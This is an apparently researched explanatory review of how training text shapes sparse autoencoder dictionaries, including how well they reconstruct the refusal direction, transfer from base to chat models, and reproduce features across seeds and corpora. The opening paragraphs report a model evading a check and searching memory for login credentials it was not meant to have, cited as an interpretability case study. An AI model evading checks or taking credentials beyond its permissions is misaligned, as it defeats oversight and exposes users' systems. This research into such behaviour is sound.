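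The labels can also suggest the wrong motive. In the blocked-setting case, a tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked evasion of a check, not a belief that evading it was wrong.

In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Steering it up also reduced the search, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behavior more common before refusals took over. The label seems to describe the feature's subject correctly, but a developer can't infer from it whether to turn the feature up or down. The effects of individual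 features also often changed during training, so the results of a steering test may not apply to a later version of the same model.

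## Dictionaries trained on web text and on chat

OpenAI trained its SAE on GPT-4o's pretraining text, and the dictionary still had a feature for the kind of villain that users request in chat. Researchers can't rely on this, because an SAE learns its features from its training text, and a concept that is common in chat but rare on web pages may never get one.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that an SAE trained on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, usually also works on the chat model fine-tuned from it. This suggested that researchers might be able to train one dictionary and reuse it for everything. Later in 2024, the same four researchers published an interim report on a case where reuse failed. They studied how a small chat model represents refusal of harmful requests.

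### Two dictionaries for one model

The researchers trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using text from the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations that also supplied OpenAI's chat examples. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical. The researchers also wrapped the Pile passages in Qwen's chat format, as if a user had sent them, so the format can't explain a difference between the dictionaries.

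They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text. The last column shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |
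| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |

Each SAE explains 6 or 7 percentage points more variance on the kind of text it was trained on, and uses fewer active features. Each figure comes from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, so small differences mean little. From this table alone, one might reasonably conclude that either SAE would do for most purposes.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The two SAEs differed much more when the researchers tested them on the refusal direction, which comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It is a difference of means:

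r = x̄(harmful) − x̄(harmless)

Here x̄(harmful) is the average last-token activation over a set of harmful instructions, and x̄(harmless) is the same average over harmless ones. The researchers used 64 pairs of instructions.

To see how much of r an SAE captures, they passed every activation through the SAE before taking the averages. Since x̂ = Df + c, the constant c is in both averages and cancels, which leaves

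r̂ = Σᵢ δᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and δᵢ is its average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. A feature that averages 1.6 on harmful instructions and 0.1 on harmless ones contributes 1.5 times its direction. A feature that averages 3.0 on both contributes nothing, however active it is.

The researchers compared r̂ with r using cosine similarity and the relative squared error, ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖². The chat SAE did clearly better on both. An SAE trained on just 100 million tokens from only the users' side of the conversations also did clearly better, at least on cosine similarity.

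A reconstruction that needs hundreds of features is hard to interpret even if accurate. The researchers therefore ranked the features by the size of δᵢ, kept the top k, and used linear regression to find the combination of those k directions closest to r. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to beat a single feature from the chat SAE.

The Pile dictionary contains features that each capture part of the refusal direction r, but none that resembles all of it. If a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of ρ with r, the best multiple of it leaves 1 − ρ² of r's squared length unexplained. As an invented example, suppose the chat feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with r, so it explains 36% and leaves 64%. Suppose also that each Pile feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 and that these features are perpendicular to one another, which real features aren't exactly. Each then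 explains 1%, so it takes 36 of them to match the one chat feature.

### The top three features

The researchers also read the top-activating examples for the three features with the largest δ in each SAE.

| SAE | Feature | δ | Where it is most active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.55 | The end of harmful requests, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 16770 | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
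| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | The end of harmless instructions |
| Pile | 9542 | 1.18 | Markers of the chat format, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 26531 | 0.99 | Line breaks and some format markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | 12276 | −0.84 | The end of harmless instructions |

Both SAEs have a feature for the end of harmless instructions, but only the chat SAE's top three features include one for the end of harmful instructions. The chemistry feature may rank so high because harmful requests are often about chemicals, but someone looking for a refusal feature would not have picked it from its label.

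All the examples used to interpret both SAEs' features came from the same chat data, about 4 million tokens. The Pile SAE's features might make more sense in examples from the Pile, but the researchers didn't report any, and they describe their reading of the features as shallow. Refusals happen in chat, though, so a feature that is hard to interpret there is of limited use for studying them.

The Pile SAE did learn a relevant feature, 25271, which is often active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers think it represents references to harm in general. A news report about a bombing would presumably activate it too.

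### Why a rare concept gets no feature

The researchers suggest that frequency explains the difference. The Pile has plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, and an SAE with 32,768 features has too few to use one on something so rare.

Training reduces the total error, so a feature's value is roughly the number of times it is needed multiplied by the error it removes each time. The table shows this calculation for a million tokens of each kind of text, using invented numbers.

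| Possible feature | Error saved per use | Uses, web | Total saved, web | Uses, chat | Total saved, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a harmful request | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Mention of harm | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Line break in chemistry text | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

If the dictionary has room for only two of these features, the SAE trained on web text will learn "mention of harm" and "line break in chemistry text", while the one trained on chat will learn "end of a harmful request" and "mention of harm". The web-trained SAE leaves out "end of a harmful request" even though that feature reduces error the most each time it is used.

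A larger dictionary would have room for all three, but only if the training text contains them. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give the probability that a feature needed on a share p of tokens never comes up in U independent tokens:

(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

For a feature needed once in 100 million tokens, the probability of missing it in 400 million tokens is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. The Pile SAE's training data therefore probably included some harmful requests, and competition from more common concepts seems a likelier explanation than their absence. Koriagin and colleagues point out that real tokens come in passages and aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide.

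Their own experiments show that explained variance, the usual measure, reveals little about rare features. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B for 640 million tokens, but in some runs they stored fewer activations and reused them. With only 40 million distinct activations, explained variance was within 0.005 of the best result. Yet by the formula, reducing the number of distinct activations from 640 million to 40 million raises the chance of never seeing that one-in-100-million feature from 0.2% to 67%, and reusing activations doesn't lower it.

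### Training text against training model

The chat SAE was trained on a chat model's activations on chat text. To find out whether the text or the model mattered more, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, with the same tokens and chat format. The table gives each SAE's scores on the kind of text it was trained on.

| Activations from | Trained on the Pile | Trained on chat |
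|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.3% explained variance, L0 of 56 | 80.1% explained variance, L0 of 54 |
| Chat model | 80.8% explained variance, L0 of 63 | 81.2% explained variance, L0 of 57 |

By these measures the four SAEs are almost equally good. But the SAE trained on the base model and chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model and the Pile. It also had a feature closer to that direction than any in the other SAE.

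A base model is a good source of refusal features even though it doesn't normally refuse anything. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* offers an explanation. Its researchers ran harmful and harmless instructions through base and chat models and found that the activations aligned with the refusal direction to a similar degree in both. They concluded that safety training reuses a direction that already exists. An SAE can learn this direction from the base model if the SAE's training text includes requests that bring it out.

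Testing on refusal favors the chat SAE, because refusals are common in chat data, so the result may not hold for other concepts. The researchers didn't run the opposite test, with a concept that is common in the Pile and rare in chat, such as legal citations. The explained variance figures suggest that the Pile SAE would do better on it.

They also list several limits. They studied one small model and one SAE design, and the replies in the chat data came from many chatbots rather than from Qwen. They trained only one SAE for each combination, without varying the sparsity penalty or the random seed. SAEs trained on the same text from different random starts also differ, but chance is a less likely explanation here because two SAEs trained separately on chat text, one for each model, both did better than the chat model's Pile SAE.

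The refusal direction itself depends on the choice of prompts. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, which share a core set of SAE features but also have others specific to a style or subject. A different set of 64 instruction pairs might therefore have changed which features ranked highest.

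In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later tested a larger model and a different kind of SAE. They took Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and continued training them on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Even with the best rescaling, a cosine of 0.86 leaves 26% of the direction's squared length unexplained, compared with 4% for 0.98.

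Yeo and colleagues call the improvement slight and note that the prediction losses are similar. On the model's own replies, though, the original SAEs raised the loss by about 0.15 on average over five layers, compared with only about 0.03 for the retrained ones. The study doesn't include SAEs that received the same amount of extra training on web text, so some of the gain could come from longer training rather than from the conversations.

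### How far SAEs transfer to chat models

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that SAEs usually transfer, perhaps because the two studies changed different things. In the earlier study, Kissane and colleagues trained every SAE on the Pile and changed only the model. The table shows their results for three chat models, tested on the Pile.

| Chat model | Loss with no SAE | Loss with chat model's SAE | Loss with base model's SAE | Explained variance, chat model's SAE | Explained variance, base model's SAE |
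|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | Far below 0% |

Measured by prediction loss, the base model's SAE does about as well as the chat model's own SAE, or better, for Mistral and Qwen. Measured by explained variance, it loses 8 points for Mistral and 17 for Qwen. "Transfer" in this study therefore means that the reconstruction preserves what the model needs to predict the next token, even if it reproduces the activation less accurately.

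The figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start-of-text marker. The base model's SAEs failed badly on these, but for Mistral, further training on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations largely fixed the problem, compared with 800 million tokens to train a new SAE.

Gemma is the one model where transfer clearly fails, probably because fine-tuning changed its weights far more than it changed those of other models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* similarly concludes that transfer depends on the model and how developers fine-tuned it.

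Kissane and colleagues also ran a small test on text from outside the Pile, using about 50 instructions and the chat models' own replies. On Mistral's replies, the explained variance of the chat model's SAE fell from 69.2% to 54.4%. Switching to the base model's SAE lowered it by only another 5 points. With Qwen, moving to the chat replies and switching SAEs each lowered explained variance by about 10 points. The training text mattered more than the model for refusal, but this doesn't mean it always matters more for average reconstruction.

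### The same dictionary, used differently

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes on a larger scale. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The training data was 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly web text. They then measured unexplained variance (1 minus explained variance).

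Switching the text from SlimPajama to LMSYS-Chat-1M, while keeping the base model, raised the SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 points. SAEs trained directly on the chat models and chat data did about 9 points better than SAEs transferred from the base model, with only a quarter as many training tokens.

Theדrop each change seems to cause could depend on which change is made first. Galichin and colleagues don't report results for the chat model on web text, so it isn't clear that changing the model would account for only 2 to 3 points there as well.

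The Qwen2.5 models lost very little from either change. The suggested reason is that their developers included a lot of conversation in the base models' training data. That would explain why the base and chat versions are similar, but it less obviously explains why an SAE trained only on SlimPajama also worked well on chat text.

Next, they ran 10 million tokens of SlimPajama through each base model and its chat version and compared the activations token by token. They kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the sets of features active in the base and chat models had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation has 100 active features, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

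Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. Feature drift can occur even when the dictionary reconstructs activations well. Suppose a layer has three coordinates and its dictionary has four directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). The base and chat models process the same token.

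| Model | Activation | Active feature | Reconstruction | Squared length missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0.1, 2.0, −0.1) | Second, at 2.0 | (0, 2.0, 0) | 0.5% |
| Chat | (1.1, 0.1, −1.7) | Fourth, at 2.0 | (1.2, 0, −1.6) | 0.7% |

The SAE reconstructs both activations almost perfectly, even though they share no active features. Reconstruction depends on whether the dictionary contains suitable directions, not on whether the two models use the same ones.

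Averages can also hide a failure. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance on ordinary tokens and none on the one token in 1,000 that ends a request, its average falls only to 79.9%, assuming that activations vary equally on both kinds of token. This is how the four Qwen SAEs could have nearly the same explained variance and still differ so much on refusal.

The overlap figures are limited too, because they cover only the tokens where the two models differ most and lack a control that changes the activations by the same amount without fine-tuning. These SAEs always keep the 100 strongest features, so even a random disturbance would replace some of them.

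In a case study of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers picked the features that were most active on harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The best combination of 64 features from the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the 64 from the base model. Only five features were in both groups. The comparison somewhat favors the chat model, because its activations also defined the refusal direction and the last token before the reply differed between the two models. In this study and the one on Qwen1.5, interventions on refusal worked better with the features that reconstructed the direction better.

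Even 64 features left about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. This is consistent with the Pile SAE's poor reconstruction of the direction from a few features, since SlimPajama probably also contains few harmful requests.

The chat model may also have features that the base model lacks. An SAE trained on the base model can't reveal them, because it can describe a chat activation only with the directions it already has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from both models and can therefore show concepts that emerge during fine-tuning as well as ones that shift. Drift is probably part of what happens in fine-tuning, but these experiments don't show that it is the only change.

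### What public SAEs learn from

Most researchers use public SAEs instead of training their own, so the text those SAEs were trained on matters. It is usually web text or a company's own pretraining data.

*Llama Scope* (2024) trained its SAEs on SlimPajama. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used in-house pretraining data. Alibaba Cloud gives the amount as 0.5 billion tokens. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models on 5 to 9 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

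| SAEs | Activations from | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Mostly base models | Google's pretraining data |
| *Llama Scope* | Base model | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2, base | Base models | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat | Chat models | The same, then conversations |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Six base models, one chat model | Alibaba's pretraining data |
| He and colleagues | Chat models | FineWeb-Edu |

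Only the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 had a separate stage of training on conversations. McDougall and colleagues took some of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M but used the Gemma models' own replies, which avoids the problem of training on other chatbots' replies. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the tools for its chat models as a way to analyze chatbot behavior. However, the published evaluations mostly use text like the pretraining data, so they provide little evidence of how well the SAEs work on conversations.

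He and colleagues chose chat models because these are closer to what people use in practice. But in the Qwen1.5 study, dictionaries trained on a chat model with web text did worse on refusal, and harmful requests are probably even rarer in educational pages than in the Pile. He and colleagues still found features that were active when a model refused. Their reconstruction tests used held-out pages from FineWeb-Edu, so they couldn't have revealed a weakness on chat.

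"Pretraining data" is also a vague description. If Qwen's pretraining data contains a lot of conversation, the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs may have been trained on many user requests, but people outside the company can't check how many.

Another option is to mix the two kinds of text. The training data for the SAEs in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was 86% general web text and about 10% real chat logs, and the rest was toxic text, jailbreaks and examples from a refusal benchmark. Even a small share of chat can make a rare concept much more common in the training data. With the invented frequencies from earlier, a mixture with 10% chat would contain about 100 harmful requests per million tokens instead of one. A feature for harmful requests would reduce error by about 1,000 units, more than ten times as much as the feature for line breaks in chemistry text, and would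 replace that feature in the dictionary.

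## How much of a dictionary comes from its corpus

An SAE trained on chat learns different features from one trained on the Pile, but so do two SAEs trained on the same text with different random seeds, because the seed determines the initial weights. Suppose two SAEs trained on different corpora share 30% of their features. To be evidence that the corpus matters, that figure must be lower than the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same corpus with different seeds, and for some SAEs it isn't.

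### Matching features between SAEs

Dictionary entries have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires first matching their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder directions (the rows of E) and once on the decoder directions (the columns of D). They count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, and call the others orphans.

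The table gives invented cosine similarities between the decoder directions of two small dictionaries, A and B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The best one-to-one pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95. Only the first pair reaches 0.7, so one third of the features are shared, provided the encoder directions agree. Some studies instead compare each feature with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary. A2 then also matches B1, and the share rises to two thirds.

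The two rules rarely disagree this much on real SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both on GPT-2 and found that the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.98. Matches above 0.7 are also very unlikely to arise by chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, and no feature then had a match above 0.7.

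### Different seeds, same text

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 42% of their features. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE were absent from all eight others. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features and different seeds shared only 30%.

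They found that dictionaries overlap less when they are wider or allow more active features per token, and more when they are trained longer. Overlap also depends on the SAE's design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. A feature counts as stable here if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

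| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (penalizes active features) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest activations) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most reproducible, but its reconstructions are the worst of the three. Changing k alone can also have a large effect. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70m for a billion tokens each, and about 64% of the features recurred in all three SAEs with k at 64, compared with about 3% with k at 256. The baseline for a corpus comparison therefore has to come from SAEs with the same model, design, width, k and amount of training as the ones being compared.

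A good label doesn't make a feature reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's orphans had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE was nearly perpendicular to it and responded to fragments of words. (They picked their examples partly for their high scores.)

Losing a feature matters less if the other SAE can represent the same thing with different features. A direction halfway between three perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as an orphan, yet the three together reproduce it exactly. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE lay mostly in the same lower-dimensional part of activation space as those of another. Removing them also did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions.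 So when SAEs trained on different corpora match poorly, part of the reason may be that they divided up the same space differently.

### What the baseline should hold constant

Each of these three studies trained its SAEs on the same text in the same order. Two SAEs trained on different corpora get different passages, so the usual comparison between seeds isn't quite the right baseline for them.

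| Comparison | Initial weights | Passages | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual seed comparison | Different | Same | Same |
| Better baseline | Different | Different | Same |
| Corpus comparison | Different | Different | Different |

Only the last two rows differ in the corpus alone. Lim and colleagues think a shared data order probably makes features easier to match. If so, the usual baseline is too high and makes the corpus look more important than it is. To get a better baseline, a researcher only has to draw a new sample of text for each seed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, the seed determined both the initial weights and the choice of text.

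### Comparing general corpora

The clearest comparison of general corpora is a blog post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*. It compares TopK SAEs with 12,288 features on one layer of GPT-2 small. The training datasets are three web-based collections and TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple stories. The percentages come from nearest-neighbor matching of decoder directions.

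| SAEs compared | Features matched |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText, two seeds | 55% |
| TinyStories, two seeds | 56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

The corpus accounts for roughly 31 of the 76 percentage points that failed to match, because 45% of the dictionary fails to match even when the corpus stays the same and only the seed changes. Switching between two web collections removed about half of the matches expected from two seeds, leaving 24%. Changing k from 16 to 64 on OpenWebText had a smaller effect, and 43% still matched.

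Every SAE used a context length of 128 tokens, and those in the corpus comparisons seem to have shared a seed. The post doesn't give the number of training tokens, but it describes all unlisted settings as identical. Sharing a seed probably raises the match between corpora, because the SAEs start from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a shared seed had helped another study match features across layers in Gemma Scope. This effect is opposite to the bias from shared passages in the seed baseline, and it is hard to know which is larger. There was also no seed baseline for RedPajama or the Pile.

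The baseline match between seeds also depends on the dictionary's width. On OpenWebText, dictionaries trained with two different seeds shared 55% of their features at 12,288 entries, 66% at 6,144 and 83% at 3,072. A corpus comparison at the smallest width would therefore have left more room for the match rate to fall below the baseline.

The post also looks at position features, which track where a token is in the text. Average activations rose and fell regularly along the text, and this pattern disappeared when the author shuffled or removed the model's position information. The post doesn't test whether these features survive a change of corpus, because it places them mainly in the earliest layers and compares corpora only at layer 8. One might expect them to survive, since every text has a first and a hundredth token.

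In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-70m. They paired features by how closely their activations correlated, dropped pairs that responded mainly to patterns such as punctuation, and measured how well the two sets of directions lined up. Their measure, SVCCA, allows for rotation and equals 1 for a perfect fit. It doesn't measure the share of features that match, so its scores aren't comparable with the numbers above.

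They also compared their own RedPajama SAEs with public ones trained on the Pile. The two sets were fairly similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 and almost unrelated at layers 2 and 4, but they differed in many ways besides the corpus.

| Setting | RedPajama SAEs | Pile SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 100 million | 8.2 billion |
| Context length | 256 | 2,049 |
| k | 32 | 16 |

Differences between dictionaries trained on different corpora could easily come from the number of tokens alone. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained every SAE on the same web collection, FineWeb, and varied only the amount of data. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with one trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens the share was 29%, although the reconstructions were already about as good as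 those of the 500-million-token run. Two full-length runs with different seeds would also share less than 100% of their features, so not all of the mismatch can be attributed to the amount of data.

Lan and colleagues' second comparison is better controlled, with 100 million tokens each from OpenWebText and RedPajama, though they don't say whether the seed or context length also changed. They found both similarities and dissimilarities, and took this as a sign that SAEs depend heavily on the dataset. However, two of their RedPajama SAEs with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.376 at matching layers, and they give no comparable average for the two corpora, so the dissimilarities may be no larger than a new seed would produce.

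### Text that the model writes itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, propose training SAEs without an outside corpus. They worry that such a corpus will contain text that is unlike anything in the model's training data or too complex for the model. They argue that an SAE trained on this text learns quirks of the dataset instead of the model's own concepts, and that its features then vary more from seed to seed.

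They solve this by having the model write the training text. Given only the marker that begins a text, the model generates tokens one at a time by sampling from its own predictions. For each model and corpus, they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on 100 million tokens (150 million for Llama 3.1 8B). They kept context length and the other settings the same across each model's corpora. They counted one-to-one matches between decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

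They first compared the models' own text with collections of instructions and answers, which should be fairly unfamiliar to Pythia models that had no instruction training.

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| The other Pythia model's | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

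The model's own text gave the most reproducible features for both models, but for the smaller model its lead over Alpaca and Open-Instruct was negligible. The second row fits the argument poorly. Both Pythia models learned from the Pile, so the smaller model's writing shouldn't be very foreign to the larger one, yet it gave features hardly more reproducible than the instructions did. Cho and colleagues count this as support because the text came from another model. Another possible explanation is that some texts are less varied or more repetitive than others, and that this affects how reproducible the features are.

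Against web text, the advantage disappeared.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Training on each model's own text did worse than training on the Pile for all five models, and worse than training on FineWeb for all but GPT-2. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned and isn't really out of distribution for them. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The very low figures for Llama 3.1 8B could also result from training on too few tokens (150 million), since longer training greatly improved matching in the other studies.

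They report better results on two other measures. The first is the share of "fake features", meaning features active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. This share was lower with the model's own text for five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, probably because they were trained on the Pile, which resembles the web collections. But fake features were rare in all cases. For Llama 3.2 1B, the percentages work out to about 5 of 14,336 features with the model's own text, 6 with the Pile and 9 with FineWeb. These features also may not be fake, since a feature for something as basic as the start of a word might reasonably be active on random tokens.

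The second measure is how well a simple classifier works on the SAE's reconstructions. SAEs trained on the model's own text came first in 12 of 18 tests, including all six on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Many of the margins were tiny, but on movie-review sentiment with Gemma, the FineWeb SAE led by almost 7 percentage points.

### Is a model's own output neutral?

A corpus sampled from the model itself still depends on the sampling method. Only about 1,000 of Gemma's 256,000 vocabulary tokens (0.4%) ever appeared as the first token of a text, compared with 21% of GPT-2's vocabulary. Over 93% of each vocabulary appeared somewhere in the text, but a narrow set of openings probably limits the range of subjects and formats. Cho and colleagues suggest choosing the first token more evenly or making the sampling more random. Either change would broaden the corpus but make it less like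 what the model normally writes.

A more basic problem is that much of the text a model processes was not written by the model. A base model sampled without a prompt will seldom produce a user's harmful request, so a dictionary trained on its output could lack a feature for refusal, much as the Pile dictionary did. It could also lack features for misspelled questions, error logs and anything else that users supply but the model rarely generates. The model's own output is a reasonable choice for studying how it writes unprompted, but for other purposes it is another narrow corpus.

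High agreement between seeds would not have shown that the corpus was neutral, either. Two TinyStories SAEs agreed with each other as well as two OpenWebText SAEs did, yet they had little in common with SAEs trained on any web collection. Cho and colleagues compared seeds within each corpus but didn't match dictionaries from different corpora. For GPT-2, two seeds agree on 52% to 54% of features with any of the three corpora. Matching the GPT-2 dictionaries across corpora would show whether the model's own text leads to much the same dictionary as the Pile or to one as distinctive as the TinyStories dictionary.

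## Dictionaries for specialised and unfamiliar text

TinyStories is an extreme case, but researchers who study medicine or chemistry have a milder form of the same problem because general text contains few of the concepts they care about.

Even very large general dictionaries have gaps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. In the same research, Anthropic estimated that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take about a billion features. Few researchers can afford a dictionary that large, so fitting a smaller one to a single field is a natural alternative.

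### Fine-tuning, starting again or adding features

Researchers can continue training a general SAE on text from a specialised field, train a small new SAE on that text alone, or freeze the general SAE and train a small second one to correct its errors. In the last method, the second SAE takes the activation x as input and learns to predict the error e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the general SAE's reconstruction. Adding the two SAEs' outputs gives the corrected reconstruction. In the first toy example, the activation was (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) and the reconstruction was (0.6, 2.0, −0.8), so the error was (−0.1, 0, −0.2). If errors in that direction are common in chemistry text, the second SAE can learn a feature for them.

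An experiment on Gemma 2B compared the three approaches using 1 to 10 million tokens of textbook text per subject. The fine-tuned SAE and the new SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But fine-tuning produced hardly any new features. The encoder barely changed, so each feature had the same top examples as before and would have received the same label.

The features of the added SAE were less like those in the general dictionary and were rarely active on ordinary web text. Two people rated 100 features each from the added SAE and the new SAE, both trained on college mathematics, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The ratings ran from 0 for a feature unrelated to mathematics to 2 for one strongly associated with it, such as a feature for the base case of a proof by induction. The added SAE scored higher on average, and the result was similar for biology. This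 is probably because the new SAE had to use part of its small dictionary on ordinary language, which the general SAE already covered for the added SAE.

The ratings measured how closely a feature was tied to the subject, and a very specific label can still be wrong. One of the added features was most active on textbook statements about associativity and never active on the web text, so nobody could have labelled it from the web text.

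Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, used much more text, a billion tokens per field. They started with an SAE trained on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations on educational web pages. The table gives the explained variance after several kinds of adaptation, done separately for each field.

| Adaptation | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General web text |
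|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 57.1% | 45.5% | 71.9% |
| Second SAE with 1,024 features | 77.4% | 71.6% | 72.5% | about 72% |
| 1,024 new entries in the same SAE | 77.4% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 70.8% to 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 85.0% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 44.8% to 51.7% |

The fine-tuned dictionary reconstructs the specialized text best by a wide margin, but it reconstructs general text very poorly. This seems to conflict with the textbook experiment, where fine-tuning changed almost nothing. A likely explanation is the amount of training, since fine-tuning here used a billion tokens, at least 100 times as many as the textbooks provided.

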